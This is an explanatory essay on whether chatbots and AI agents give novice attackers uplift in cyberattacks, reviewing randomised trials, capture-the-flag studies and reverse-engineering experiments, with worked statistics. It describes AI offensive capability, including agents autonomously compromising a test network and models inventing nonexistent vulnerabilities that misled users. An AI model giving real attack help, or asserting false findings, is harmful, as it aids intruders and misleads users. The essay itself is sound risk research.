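# Whether conversational AI lowers the skill needed for cyberattacks

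## Public hacking resources and what interactive help adds

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, disrupt or take control of a computer system without its owner's permission. Many attacks depend on a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent, and an exploit, the code or procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits has traditionally taken years of training. Using published ones takes less training, but still some. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to ask an AI model about this material and get an answer in plain language. How much this lowers the skill an attacker needs is disputed.

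Public hacking material is old and abundant, largely because defenders need it too. Security specialists write manuals and tutorials, and beginners can practise legally on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden text. When someone reports a flaw, the software's maker usually publishes an advisory that describes the flaw and its fix, often in little detail. Most flaws reported this way also get a number in a public register, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Researchers may then post a proof of concept, which demonstrates that someone can trigger the flaw but is not a full exploit. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 470,921 proof-of-concept reports from 13 public databases for *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*.

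Some public hacking resources come ready to run. Metasploit, a free attack framework released in 2003, packages exploits as modules with a few settings to fill in. Professionals use it to test their own networks, but such tools also made "script kiddies" possible, attackers who run tools written by others without understanding them. The skill needed for an attack had therefore already fallen considerably before chatbots arrived.

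Security patches also reveal information, because specialists can compare a program before and after a fix to work out what flaw it repaired, a technique called patch diffing. Brumley and colleagues showed in 2008 that software could generate some exploits from patches automatically. A vulnerability that has been disclosed or patched but remains exploitable on systems that lack a fix is called an N-day. The time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given system is called the patch gap.

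Manuals, tutorials, exploit databases and ready-made tools are static resources that cannot answer a user's questions. Interactive help is an AI model's response to the user's own question, error message or situation.

### Why the public material was not enough

Even trained people often fail with published attack material. Dang and colleagues could match only 21.1% of the 234,982 CVE entries they checked to a proof-of-concept report, partly because many reports omit the CVE number. The available reports lacked about 30% of the components a reader needs. Only 58% gave the steps that trigger the flaw, and fewer than 1% described what the reader should see if the attempt worked.

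Dang and colleagues then had a team of eight or ten people (the paper gives both figures) try to reproduce 150 flaws, at first using only the reports. All were postdocs or graduate students with more than three years in security. At this stage they reproduced 42 of the flaws (28%): 34 of the 83 that only required running supplied code, and 8 of the 67 that required steps by hand. Dang and colleagues suspect that people who write reports with manual steps assume the reader already knows the system, and so leave out details. Incomplete reports were a problem before chatbots. *NICE* (2026), a paper on making vulnerabilities easier to reproduce, cites an earlier study in which more than 3,600 hours of manual work reproduced 54.9% of 368 memory-error flaws. Missing or ambiguous information in the reports was a major cause of the failures.

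A novice, meaning someone untrained in attacking computer systems, faces the same gaps with much less knowledge to fill them. The novice can't understand the error message or tell which parts of a published example to change for a different version or configuration. Even when a step works, the next one may be unclear, since exploit databases list products and flaws but don't track the reader's progress.

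### The same problem with a search engine and with a chatbot

As a harmless example, a student who wants to learn web security might download a practice lab, a deliberately flawed website that runs only on the student's own laptop. The tutorial is four years old, and the installation stops halfway with a long error message about incompatible versions.

With a search engine, the student pastes in the last line of the error message and gets a dozen forum threads. Several discuss the same message with a different cause, and one has a solution for another operating system. Another recommends "pinning the dependency", which the student has to look up. A patient student might work through this in an evening, but a less patient one gives up.

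The student pastes the whole error message and the tutorial's instructions into a chatbot. The reply explains that the tutorial uses an older release of the programming language than the one on the laptop. It also explains what a dependency is, recommends installing the older release alongside the new one, and lists the next steps. If the next step fails too, the student pastes in the new error.

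That exchange contains four kinds of help, and static resources provide some of them better than others. A good textbook already offers explanation at the user's own level, if the reader finds the right one. Turning specialist text into a plan is harder to do with a book, because the plan depends on what the reader has and wants. Debugging from the user's own error message is harder still, because a forum thread helps only if somebody else had the same problem for the same reason. The fourth kind, encouragement, is easy to overlook. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial for the research organisation RAND, uses the term "onboarding" for early gains that may include the motivation to carry on. A chatbot can also be wrong, and a novice is badly placed to notice.

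In the second stage of the reproduction experiment, Dang and colleagues let participants use any tools and knowledge they had, and the number of flaws reproduced rose from 42 to 118, or 78.7%. The 76 additional successes give a rough idea of how much each kind of help matters. Participants achieved 27 of them by combining several public reports on the same flaw, which did not require a chatbot. A chatbot helped with the other 49: it inferred missing details, such as which operating system to use, in 37 cases, diagnosed an error in nine, and adapted an outdated demonstration to a current system in three. In one of the nine, which closely resembles the student's trouble, the chatbot traced an error message to the version of the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, a cause the participants had not thought of.

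Up to 49 of the 76 rescues depended on a chatbot. The true number is probably smaller, because no comparison group attempted the second stage without one, and experienced researchers would surely have solved some of these cases anyway. They were also working on machines they had set up themselves, which nobody was defending. For 22 of the 32 flaws they never solved, they could not build the necessary environment, often because the vulnerable software was closed or no longer available, so better explanations would not have helped.

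### The claim, and the objection that it was all public already

Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* that language models can lower the barrier to malicious activity by "distilling complex exploitation knowledge into natural-language instructions". The paper is Amazon's safety evaluation of what was then its most capable model. Nova Premier did better than its predecessor on questions about security knowledge, but showed no consistent improvement on capture-the-flag challenges. Some of those failures reflect guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse or limit harmful help, so the score does not separate what the model could not do from what Amazon had stopped it from doing. These tests also compared one model with another, so they do not show whether a person gets further with Nova Premier than without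 it.

AI companies broadly share this worry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a consensus statement from large developers, describes the danger as "specialized knowledge, troubleshooting guidance, or procedural instruction" that appreciably reduces the skill, money or time a low-skilled attacker needs. This is close to the explanation, debugging and planning in the student's exchange. Several companies' thresholds require a "significant" or "material" improvement, but the Forum acknowledges that the industry has not yet agreed on what those words mean.

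The standard objection is that a chatbot adds nothing by repeating an exploit that anyone could find with a search. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which examines the risks of AI models that anyone can download, makes a careful version of this objection to a 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues. It criticizes their cybersecurity argument for offering no comparison with other ways to get the same help, such as finding similar information on the internet.

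The objection is correct that this information is not secret, but having information does not ensure the ability to use it. Trained researchers working from a published report failed at first 72% of the time. The objection still supports measuring AI's effect against the right baseline. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) builds this into its definition of marginal risk, which covers only threats that AI introduces or amplifies beyond traditional attack methods.

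Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* also counts only help beyond what public research and existing tools such as internet search provide. Its threshold is crossed when a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of the field, becomes able to discover new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The threshold would therefore miss a model that only helped large numbers of complete beginners use old exploits.

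### Defining uplift

Uplift is the improvement in a person's results with AI help, compared with the same kind of person without it. For a task that either succeeds or fails:

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

Here P stands for probability, and both groups keep their access to static resources. Subtraction matters because raw success rates mislead. If 80% of people complete a task with a chatbot and 75% complete it without one, the uplift is 5 percentage points. If 20% complete a harder task with a chatbot and 2% without, the uplift is 18 points, even though most of the chatbot users failed. (These figures, like all the worked numbers below, are invented for illustration.)

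Researchers estimate the two probabilities by giving AI access to one group and withholding it from a similar one, ideally assigning people at random. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, which makes it harder to keep AI from the second group and can lead researchers to underestimate what the chatbot adds. Denying that group all web access would lead them to overestimate it.

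### Why one hard step can cancel the rest

Most real attacks involve several steps, which security specialists call an attack chain. Every step must succeed for the attack to reach its goal. A widely used version from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven stages: the attacker studies the target, prepares a tool, delivers it, exploits a flaw, installs software to keep access, sets up remote control, and carries out the attack's purpose, such as stealing data.

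If every step of an attack is necessary, the probability that the attack succeeds is the product of each step's probability of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. With five steps at 50% each, the attacker succeeds about 3% of the time. Raising every step to 70% increases this to about 17%. If one of the five steps is much harder and stays at 5% while the other four rise from 50% to 70%, the attacker's overall chance of success rises only from about 0.3% to about 1.2%.

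| Five-step attack, illustrative numbers | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps rise from 50% to 70% | 3% | 17% | 14 points | 5.4 |
| Four steps rise from 50% to 70%, one stays at 5% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.9 points | 3.8 |
| Four steps stay at 50%, the hard one rises from 5% to 50% | 0.3% | 3% | 2.8 points | 10 |

The last row shows that help with the one hard step raises the chance of success more than help with all four of the others, so it matters which step the help applies to. The choice between reporting a difference and a ratio also matters, because an attack that becomes "nearly four times as likely to succeed" may still fail 99 times in 100. But attackers can try repeatedly. Over a hundred independent attempts, a success rate of 0.3% gives about a 27% chance of at least one success, and 1.2% gives about 70%.

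Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, organise Google DeepMind's approach around such bottlenecks. They assess how much time, effort and specialised knowledge each stage takes a human attacker, and how hard it is to repeat across many targets. They argue that the main danger is a "cost collapse", in which AI reduces these demands at the stages that used to keep less capable people out. One such stage is finding a previously unknown flaw, which can take experts months.

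To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues identified seven representative types of attack from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks, then wrote 50 challenges based on the difficult stages. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 challenges, but none of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI at that point gave attackers speed and scale but did not enable disruptive change, a conclusion that quickly became outdated. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, reports that AI capabilities as of April 2026 had made offensive skills much more widely available. An agent is an AI model that runs commands and acts on the results itself, instead of only advising a person.

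### More attackers, more attempts, more successes, more harm

Uplift per attempt is only part of what a lower barrier could do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the expected yearly damage from a type of attack by multiplying four factors:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success per attempt) × damage per success

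A chatbot could raise any of these. It might draw in people who would never have tried, let one person make more attempts in a year, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or help an attacker reach a more valuable target.

The factors can also move in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 people make two attempts each per year and 1% of attempts succeed, which gives 20 break-ins. If a chatbot draws in another 1,000 people who also make two attempts each but succeed only 0.2% of the time, break-ins rise to 24 while the average success rate falls to 0.6%. Someone who looked only at the success rate would conclude that attackers had become less capable.

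Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into handing over access) to state espionage. For each, they estimated a baseline without meaningful AI help, then how the factors would change with help from AI models that had particular scores on two security benchmarks. They report uplift as a ratio to the baseline, so their figures cannot be compared with percentage-point differences. They estimated that the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. No single factor drove the increase across scenarios, and in their estimates AI did not consistently help low-skilled attackers more than skilled ones.

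These estimates are structured guesses, and Murray and colleagues call them illustrative. Nine human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, in which attackers lock up a firm's data and demand payment. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model play various experts. Where the team could compare the two, the humans predicted far larger increases in damage than the model did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

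The four factors help show what each kind of evidence can establish. An experiment that gives recruited volunteers a target can measure the probability of success, but not how many people would attempt an attack only because a chatbot was there to help. Evidence of that has to come from criminals' own discussions and from actual intrusions. The Frontier Model Forum does not settle how to weigh a small improvement for many beginners against a large improvement for one attacker.

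## A randomised trial of chatbots for lower-skilled attackers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned RAND to measure uplift in a randomised trial. The trial focused on people less skilled than expert attackers, because little was known about how much AI helps them. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 and published the results in May 2026. On the easiest of three attacks, people with AI succeeded somewhat more often than those without it, but the differences in completion were generally too small to distinguish from chance.

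The trial was probably too small to show that chatbots made no difference, and some of its other results suggest that AI helped beginners with the early steps.

### Who took part and what they had to do

Half of the 157 participants had access to AI tools, and the rest were in control groups without them. Because participants were assigned at random, the two halves should have been about equally talented and determined, so a large enough difference in their results would suggest that the AI caused it.

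Aguirre and colleagues reported results for two skill tiers, novices and "technical" participants. The technical tier was fairly advanced, and Sperisen and colleagues mention that some of its members had a background in cybersecurity. Neither tier was meant to represent professional attackers.

Participants had eight hours for capture-the-flag challenges on network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges included three complete attack chains of differing difficulty. Each chain was a series of questions, so the researchers could see how far someone got before giving up or running out of time.

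The AI group could use several of the leading models of the time: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, which could explain an error or suggest a command, but the participant had to run the command and report what happened.

The summary of the trial describes the control groups only as having no AI access. The figures below measure uplift as defined earlier if those groups could search the web, but overstate it if they couldn't.

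### Who finished, and how fast

On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI than without it, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. On the more difficult chains, almost everyone failed with or without AI.

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern in other studies in which AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones. They say the evidence for this is limited.

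AI may also have saved time. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. At the novices' ratio, a task that takes five and a half hours without AI would take two and a half with it, which would leave an attacker time for more attempts.

The speed figures need more caution than the completion figures because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have failed, their long times would raise the AI group's average, while similar people in the control group would be left out. The true saving would then be larger than the ratio of 2.2 implies. With few finishers, a handful of unusually quick people could also make the saving look larger than it was.

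### Getting started and carrying on

The novices' uplift was strongest on the first questions of the attack chains. Aguirre and colleagues attribute this "onboarding" uplift to some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, a boost to performance across all the tasks.

Onboarding help and execution help can produce the same number of completed attacks. In an invented example, 100 novices attempt a four-step attack. Without AI, 50% complete the first step, and 60% of those who reach each later step complete it. Onboarding help raises the first rate to 80% and leaves the others unchanged. Execution help raises the success rate at every step by about an eighth.

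| Novices out of 100 who complete each step (illustrative) | Without AI | With onboarding help | With execution help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 50 | 80 | 56 |
| Step 2 | 30 | 48 | 38 |
| Step 3 | 18 | 29 | 26 |
| Step 4 (attack complete) | 11 | 17 | 17 |

Seventeen novices finish with either kind of help. With onboarding help, the advantage over the unassisted group is 30 people at the first step and shrinks to six by the last. With execution help, it stays between six and eight throughout. The advantage in the trial was concentrated at the beginning, which fits onboarding help better.

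The example assumes that the extra people who get past the first step are as able as those who manage it alone. They would probably be less able and drop out faster at later steps, so onboarding help could get many more people past the first step and still add very few completed attacks.

The onboarding part of the trial is the most directly relevant to whether chatbots help confused beginners get started. A beginner with a manual and a list of tools may not know which tool to open first, and a chatbot can suggest one. However, the trial does not separate skill from motivation. Novices may carry on because they have learned how the opening steps work, or only because the chatbot is encouraging, in which case they may be no better prepared for the next obstacle.

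If AI mostly helps people begin, defenders should expect more beginners who persist for longer, though many will still fail at the harder steps. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that companies adapt to more persistent attackers and keep patching known vulnerabilities, and that AI developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers. This advice rests more on the onboarding result than on the completion rates, and a larger trial would need to confirm that result.

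### When the chatbot refused

Half of the roughly 78 participants with AI access (about 39 people) had a model refuse to answer at some point. Of those, 40% (about 16 people, or one in five of all the AI users) needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues report that refusals made participants less efficient.

The trial therefore tested the models with their guardrails on. This was the right way to measure what a member of the public could get from these products in late 2025, but the results probably understate how much the same models could have helped without restrictions. The size of the difference is hard to estimate, because the other half of the AI users met no refusals and nearly everyone still failed the harder chains.

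Refusals may also have affected where the uplift appeared. Early questions in an attack chain often resemble ordinary coursework, such as what a network service does or how to read a tool's output. Later questions look more like an attack, so models are more likely to refuse them. If that happened here, some of the difference between onboarding and execution would come from the guardrails rather than from what the models were able to explain. Testing this conjecture would require a group with unrestricted models.

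### Why an insignificant result is not proof of no effect

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A result that isn't significant can mean that AI had no effect, or that the trial was too small to detect one. A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size.

A rough calculation shows how much power a trial of this size has. If the two tiers were about equal in size, there would have been about 40 novices with AI and 40 without. Suppose that around 30% of novices complete the easiest chain. The usual 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups is then:

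margin ≈ 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.20, or 20 percentage points

An observed gain of 18 points would fall just short of statistical significance. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 38, so the chatbot might be useless or might more than double a novice's chances.

Under the same assumptions, if AI raised completion by 18 points, a trial with 40 people per group would fail to detect the gain more than half the time. Detecting it four times in five, a common target, would take about 100 novices per group. Detecting a 5-point gain at similar completion rates would take about 1,300 per group. Combining the tiers would not have given a clear result either, because the average gain across both would be about 12 points, with a margin of error of about 14.

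The same uncertainty could also make the chatbot's effect look too large. With three chains and two tiers, there were at least six completion rates to compare, and the largest of several noisy differences tends to exaggerate the true effect. The claim that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still, because it compares two uncertain differences. The margin of error on the 13-point gap between them would be about 28 points.

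Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, which makes any effect of AI on them difficult to detect. Suppose that 2% of people could complete such a chain alone and 4% could with a chatbot. The chatbot would double the number of successful attackers, but a trial would need more than 1,100 people in each group to detect this reliably.

The trial is good evidence that a chatbot of 2025 could not get most non-experts through a difficult attack in a day. If, say, two of the 78 AI users completed a hard chain, the true success rate for people like them would probably be below about 9%. The trial is much weaker evidence that the chatbot did not help at all.

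### Similar experiments before and since

Meta had the same difficulty in 2024, when it tested its Llama 3 405B model with 62 employee volunteers. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that each volunteer had an hour to break into a practice machine using a search engine, then another hour to break into a different machine using both a search engine and the model. Half were experts in offensive security. The other 31 counted as novices, but all of them could use a Linux terminal (a text window for typing commands), so they were well ahead of complete beginners.

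The novices completed 39 attack phases with the model and 32 without it. This 22% increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.34, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time). No novice completed all four phases of an attack. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

Everyone used the model in the second hour, so practice from the first could have inflated its apparent benefit, while tiredness or an upcoming meeting could have reduced it. Wan and colleagues randomised which machine came first, but that doesn't remove either problem. They acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects. The volunteers used an unmoderated version of the model, so guardrails cannot explain the weak result.

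Of the 31 novices, 22 felt they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model, and the group as a whole reported significantly less mental effort. These impressions were almost unrelated to how much each person's times improved, which is a reason not to rely on users' own accounts of how much a chatbot helped them. However, a task that feels easier might still keep a beginner going.

A small trial yields more information if it counts how many steps each person completes, as Meta did, instead of only whether they finish. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, used this measure with 38 novices who made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Some attempts used code written by AI models of mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Participants with the AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The interval excludes zero, so the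 gain is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain.

Che and colleagues also analysed the results task by task. A randomly chosen participant with AI code had a 59% chance of outperforming one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The confidence interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result was not statistically significant. They attribute the lack of significance to having only eight tasks.

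They also found signs of skill-levelling. Among people who completed tasks both with and without AI code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this could be regression to the mean if the ranking came from the unassisted attempts, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time, with or without help. Still, the result is in the same direction as the larger gain among novices in the RAND trial. The two studies are also compatible in another respect, since a person can get one step further and still not complete the attack.

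A laboratory trial in biology had a similar result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found that 5.2% of novices with AI completed a core sequence of virus-production tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, although novices with AI tended to get further through the steps.

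Small trials can detect an effect if it is large enough. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). They paired participants by experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to have access to AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated company network. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI found a weakness on the internal network behind the firewall, compared with three of the 20 without it, a gap of 50 percentage points.

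The participants were not beginners and used an AI agent, so the result is weak evidence about novices using chatbots, but it does show what a trial of this size can detect. If chatbots had produced a 50-point gain on the RAND trial's easiest chain, Aguirre and colleagues would almost certainly have detected it.

### Volunteers are not criminals

Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the participants still differ from real attackers. Volunteers work on an assigned target that certainly has a solution, while a criminal may not know whether a target has a usable flaw and risks arrest by trying to find out. The trial was easier than a real attack in these respects. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that capture-the-flag challenges have no active defenders to notice an intruder and respond.

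In other respects a criminal has it easier. Someone who fails after eight hours can return the next day, buy a ready-made tool or ask an accomplice. Criminals can also abandon a difficult target for a weaker one, and they may be much more motivated than a volunteer with nothing at stake. We can't tell from these differences whether AI would help more or less outside the trial. Extra time, for instance, might allow a novice to overcome obstacles without a chatbot or to use the chatbot's advice more fully.

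The ability to carry out an attack also doesn't guarantee that more people will attempt one. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) notes that phishing attributed to language models did not seem to rise drastically after the release of ChatGPT, although AI developers had reported some criminal use. This is modest evidence, because a well-written message doesn't reveal who or what wrote it, which makes such attacks hard to attribute. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity, which would help with attribution.

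### The models are already old

The trial's models date from August 2025 or earlier, and AI has become much better at cyberattacks since then. AISI tracks this with a "time horizon", the length of security tasks a model can complete on its own, measured by how long they take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Between August 2025 and December 2026, the time horizon would have grown about fourfold at the slower rate or tenfold at the faster one. Growth may have been faster still, because AISI later found that recent models exceeded its earlier trends.

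In early 2024, *Hacking with AI* (DFRLab, 2024), a report from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, said there was not yet evidence that language models could complete several phases of an attack without human intervention. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that by December 2026, two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network on their own in AISI's tests. The testers had not planted a route for the models to find.

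A longer time horizon doesn't translate directly into uplift for a person, because a novice may not know what to ask for or how to judge the answer. Trials with people are therefore still useful, but they are slow. The RAND trial took about five months to run and another four to publish. Over those nine months, AISI's slower estimate would imply that the models' time horizon roughly doubled. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of such studies. The solutions they describe include standard task libraries and evaluation systems with recorded versions, which would make it easier to repeat a trial when new models appear.

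The way people use AI has also changed. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, nearly all of them apparently in mainland China. Of the 159 who had used AI for this work in the previous year, only 8.8% relied mainly on a conversational chatbot like those in the RAND trial, while more than half mainly used general coding agents. Criminal beginners may not work the same way, but many of them can get the same products. When Sperisen and colleagues gave the trial's challenges to a general coding agent in 2026, it solved all of them.

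## How learners use AI when they are stuck

Several studies recorded what students, contest players and security professionals typed into a chatbot when a step failed, and what they did with the reply, all in legal exercises. Counting who completes an attack shows little of this behavior. Some beginners got past obstacles that would otherwise have stopped them, while others spent hours following wrong answers.

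### What people ask

The largest collection comes from *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026), which followed 309 students through a 15-week university introduction to security in spring 2025. Most of the grade depended on capture-the-flag challenges. Of the 293 students in the survey analysis, 77% knew little or nothing about security, although all had taken courses in programming and computer architecture. An AI tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4o could see each student's latest file and recent commands. It was instructed to guide students with questions instead of giving answers.

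Students mostly asked the tutor for help with debugging and next steps. Of their 142,526 messages, 34.7% asked it to check or fix something the student had already tried, 17.2% asked how to carry out a step, and 13.3% asked for direction because the student was stuck. Another 21.8% supplied information, such as pasted output. Only 7.8% asked for an explanation of a concept or of the challenge, and 3.5% asked for a complete solution. An ordinary chatbot might receive more requests for solutions, since this tutor usually refused them.

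Just over half the conversations ended within three messages. The longer ones were split about equally between two styles. In "reactive" conversations, the student usually began confused, then pasted in code and errors and waited for the tutor to find the problem. In "proactive" ones, the student began with a specific question or a partial solution. Proactive conversations were associated with equal or higher completion rates than reactive ones in all nine parts of the course, and the gap grew from under 1 percentage point on introductory material to 14.3 points on the most advanced.

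Better questions may not have caused the better results, because a student who already understands the material will find it easier to ask a precise question and to finish the challenge, with or without a tutor. But question quality could explain why the gap widens on harder problems, if the tutor can infer what a student needs from a vague question about an easy problem but not about a hard one.

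### Getting past an obstacle

A search engine is little help to someone who doesn't know the name of what they are looking for. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes an occasional player who met an unfamiliar restriction on the input a program would accept. An AI assistant named the type of restriction and pointed to the general approach. It did not produce the solution, but its help kept the player working on a problem they would probably have abandoned. The paper draws on the researchers' own contest experience and three interviews, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

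*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) gives a longer account of one beginner, an undergraduate who is also one of the paper's two authors. The student had worked with computer systems for about six years but had never tried a capture-the-flag challenge. With an AI agent designed for security work, the student attempted five challenges from an Austrian national competition and solved four. For comparison, Schachner and Wachter surveyed 29 people who had tried the competition's challenges, though at most 18 reported results for any one challenge.

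The student was often slow. One beginner-level challenge took seven hours, compared with an average of 1.8 hours for the others, partly because the agent could not use a debugging tool properly and the student had to do a calculation by hand. The student spent ten hours and made 20 attempts on the unsolved challenge. But the challenge rated hardest took the student four hours, while the few others who reported a time averaged nearly eight.

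The student said the hardest part beforehand was not knowing "how and where to start". The agent helped mainly by laying out possible approaches and breaking the problem into small steps, which resembles the onboarding uplift in the RAND trial. The student was motivated and had a technical background, and the agent's developer provided early access and documentation, so this single case is weak evidence of how a typical beginner would do.

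### Handing over the whole problem

People under time pressure use AI differently from how they expect to. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 players, mostly undergraduates, in a 24-hour contest with 17 new challenges. The players could use several of Anthropic's Claude models through a chat assistant, and 38 did, producing 2,299 messages.

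Before the contest, most players said they preferred to understand any code or command before running it. During the contest, the most common approach was to paste in the entire challenge and ask the assistant to solve it. When the assistant suggested a command, the player typically sent back the output 23 seconds later, and players almost never rejected a suggestion. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed six of the logs and thought that some players had ended up doing little more than passing text between the model and the computer.

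Players with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with little. The more experienced players broke problems into steps more often, and the strongest players also supplied their own hypotheses and picked out the relevant results. Some of the weakest teams submitted the same challenge repeatedly in one conversation, hoping for a better answer. Tang and colleagues call this "answer shopping", and it worked 13% of the time.

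However, Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by asking how many security challenges each person had already solved with AI. This also measures practice at security challenges, so the gap between 62% and 27% can't all be due to better questions.

One player with no security experience did noticeably better than most of the others without experience, solving several challenges and finishing second in that group. This player kept asking for information and used what they learned in later requests. Afterwards, the player said their greatest limitation had been not knowing what to ask.

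### Following a wrong answer

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers and defenders both use it to look for flaws. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 self-described experts and 24 self-described novices. Each participant analysed two programs, one with AI help and one without, in a random arrangement. The novices had an average of two years' experience in reverse engineering, so they were not beginners in the sense used elsewhere. For each program, participants explained in writing how someone could obtain a protected file from it, and two researchers graded the explanation from 0 to 8.

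The AI features could summarise a section of code, suggest names for its parts, recognise standard algorithms and look for vulnerabilities. The vulnerability feature worked badly. Three participants reported a nonexistent buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the space reserved for its data. In each case the AI had suggested the flaw, and the participant had spent more than three times as long as average on that section of code.

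Participants who used the vulnerability feature more tended to understand the programs less (a correlation of −0.35, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). The feature may have misled them, or people who were already confused may have been more likely to try it. Participants used it only 34 times in total, so this is weak evidence either way.

AI did not make mistakes more common overall. Ten of the 48 explanations written with AI contained a misunderstanding, and so did ten of the 48 written without it. EURECOM, one of the institutions behind the study, wrote in a summary that AI suggestions caused false leads in about 20% of sessions. But that percentage matches the share of all 96 explanations that contained a misunderstanding, and half of those were written without AI. The three invented flaws are better evidence of harm, because someone may need hours to disprove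 a plausible false lead.

Basque and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o. Later models are much better at finding vulnerabilities, but false or unsupported claims still occur. In the penetration-testing experiment by Yu and colleagues, which used the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, participants with AI submitted 411 claimed findings, and expert reviewers rejected 25.5% of them. Participants without AI submitted 139, and reviewers rejected about 19%. The rejection rates are fairly close, but AI users submitted so many more claims that reviewers rejected about five per person on average, compared with one or two per person without AI. Some of the rejected claims were true but repeated another finding or added nothing to it.

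A model can also stop too early, and a beginner has little basis for deciding whether to accept that or tell it to keep looking. In one session, the model reported that the attack routes it had tried were exhausted. The participant told it to look more widely, and it then reached the internal network. In another, the model reported that no viable routes remained, and the participant accepted this and stopped.

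### Does AI level skill or amplify it?

AI might narrow the skill gap by giving less skilled people knowledge that experts already have. Or it might amplify existing skill, as some users of cybercrime forums believe, because users need to know what to ask and to recognise a wrong answer.

The reverse-engineering experiment is evidence that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts. With AI, novices' understanding rate (points scored per minute) rose by about 98%, from 0.04 to 0.07 (p = 0.03). The experts' rate did not change significantly, and novices with AI no longer differed significantly from experts. Novices also gained more in the RAND trial, though that result was statistically uncertain.

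However, a novice who matches an expert's pace may not match the expert's understanding, because someone who stops early with a few correct points can have a high rate. Across both programs, with and without AI, novices averaged 3.1 points out of 8 and experts 4.8. The AI-assisted novices also varied widely, with five among the ten participants with the highest rates and nine among the ten with the lowest.

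Yu and colleagues did not compare skill tiers, but their participants' scores also look more like levelling. The median score was 56.5 with AI and 13 without it, and the person with AI outscored their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs. However, the highest score, 158, came from someone working without AI, while the best AI user scored 135. AI may have narrowed the differences between participants by raising the middle of the group but not the top, although a single exceptional tester could also explain the top score.

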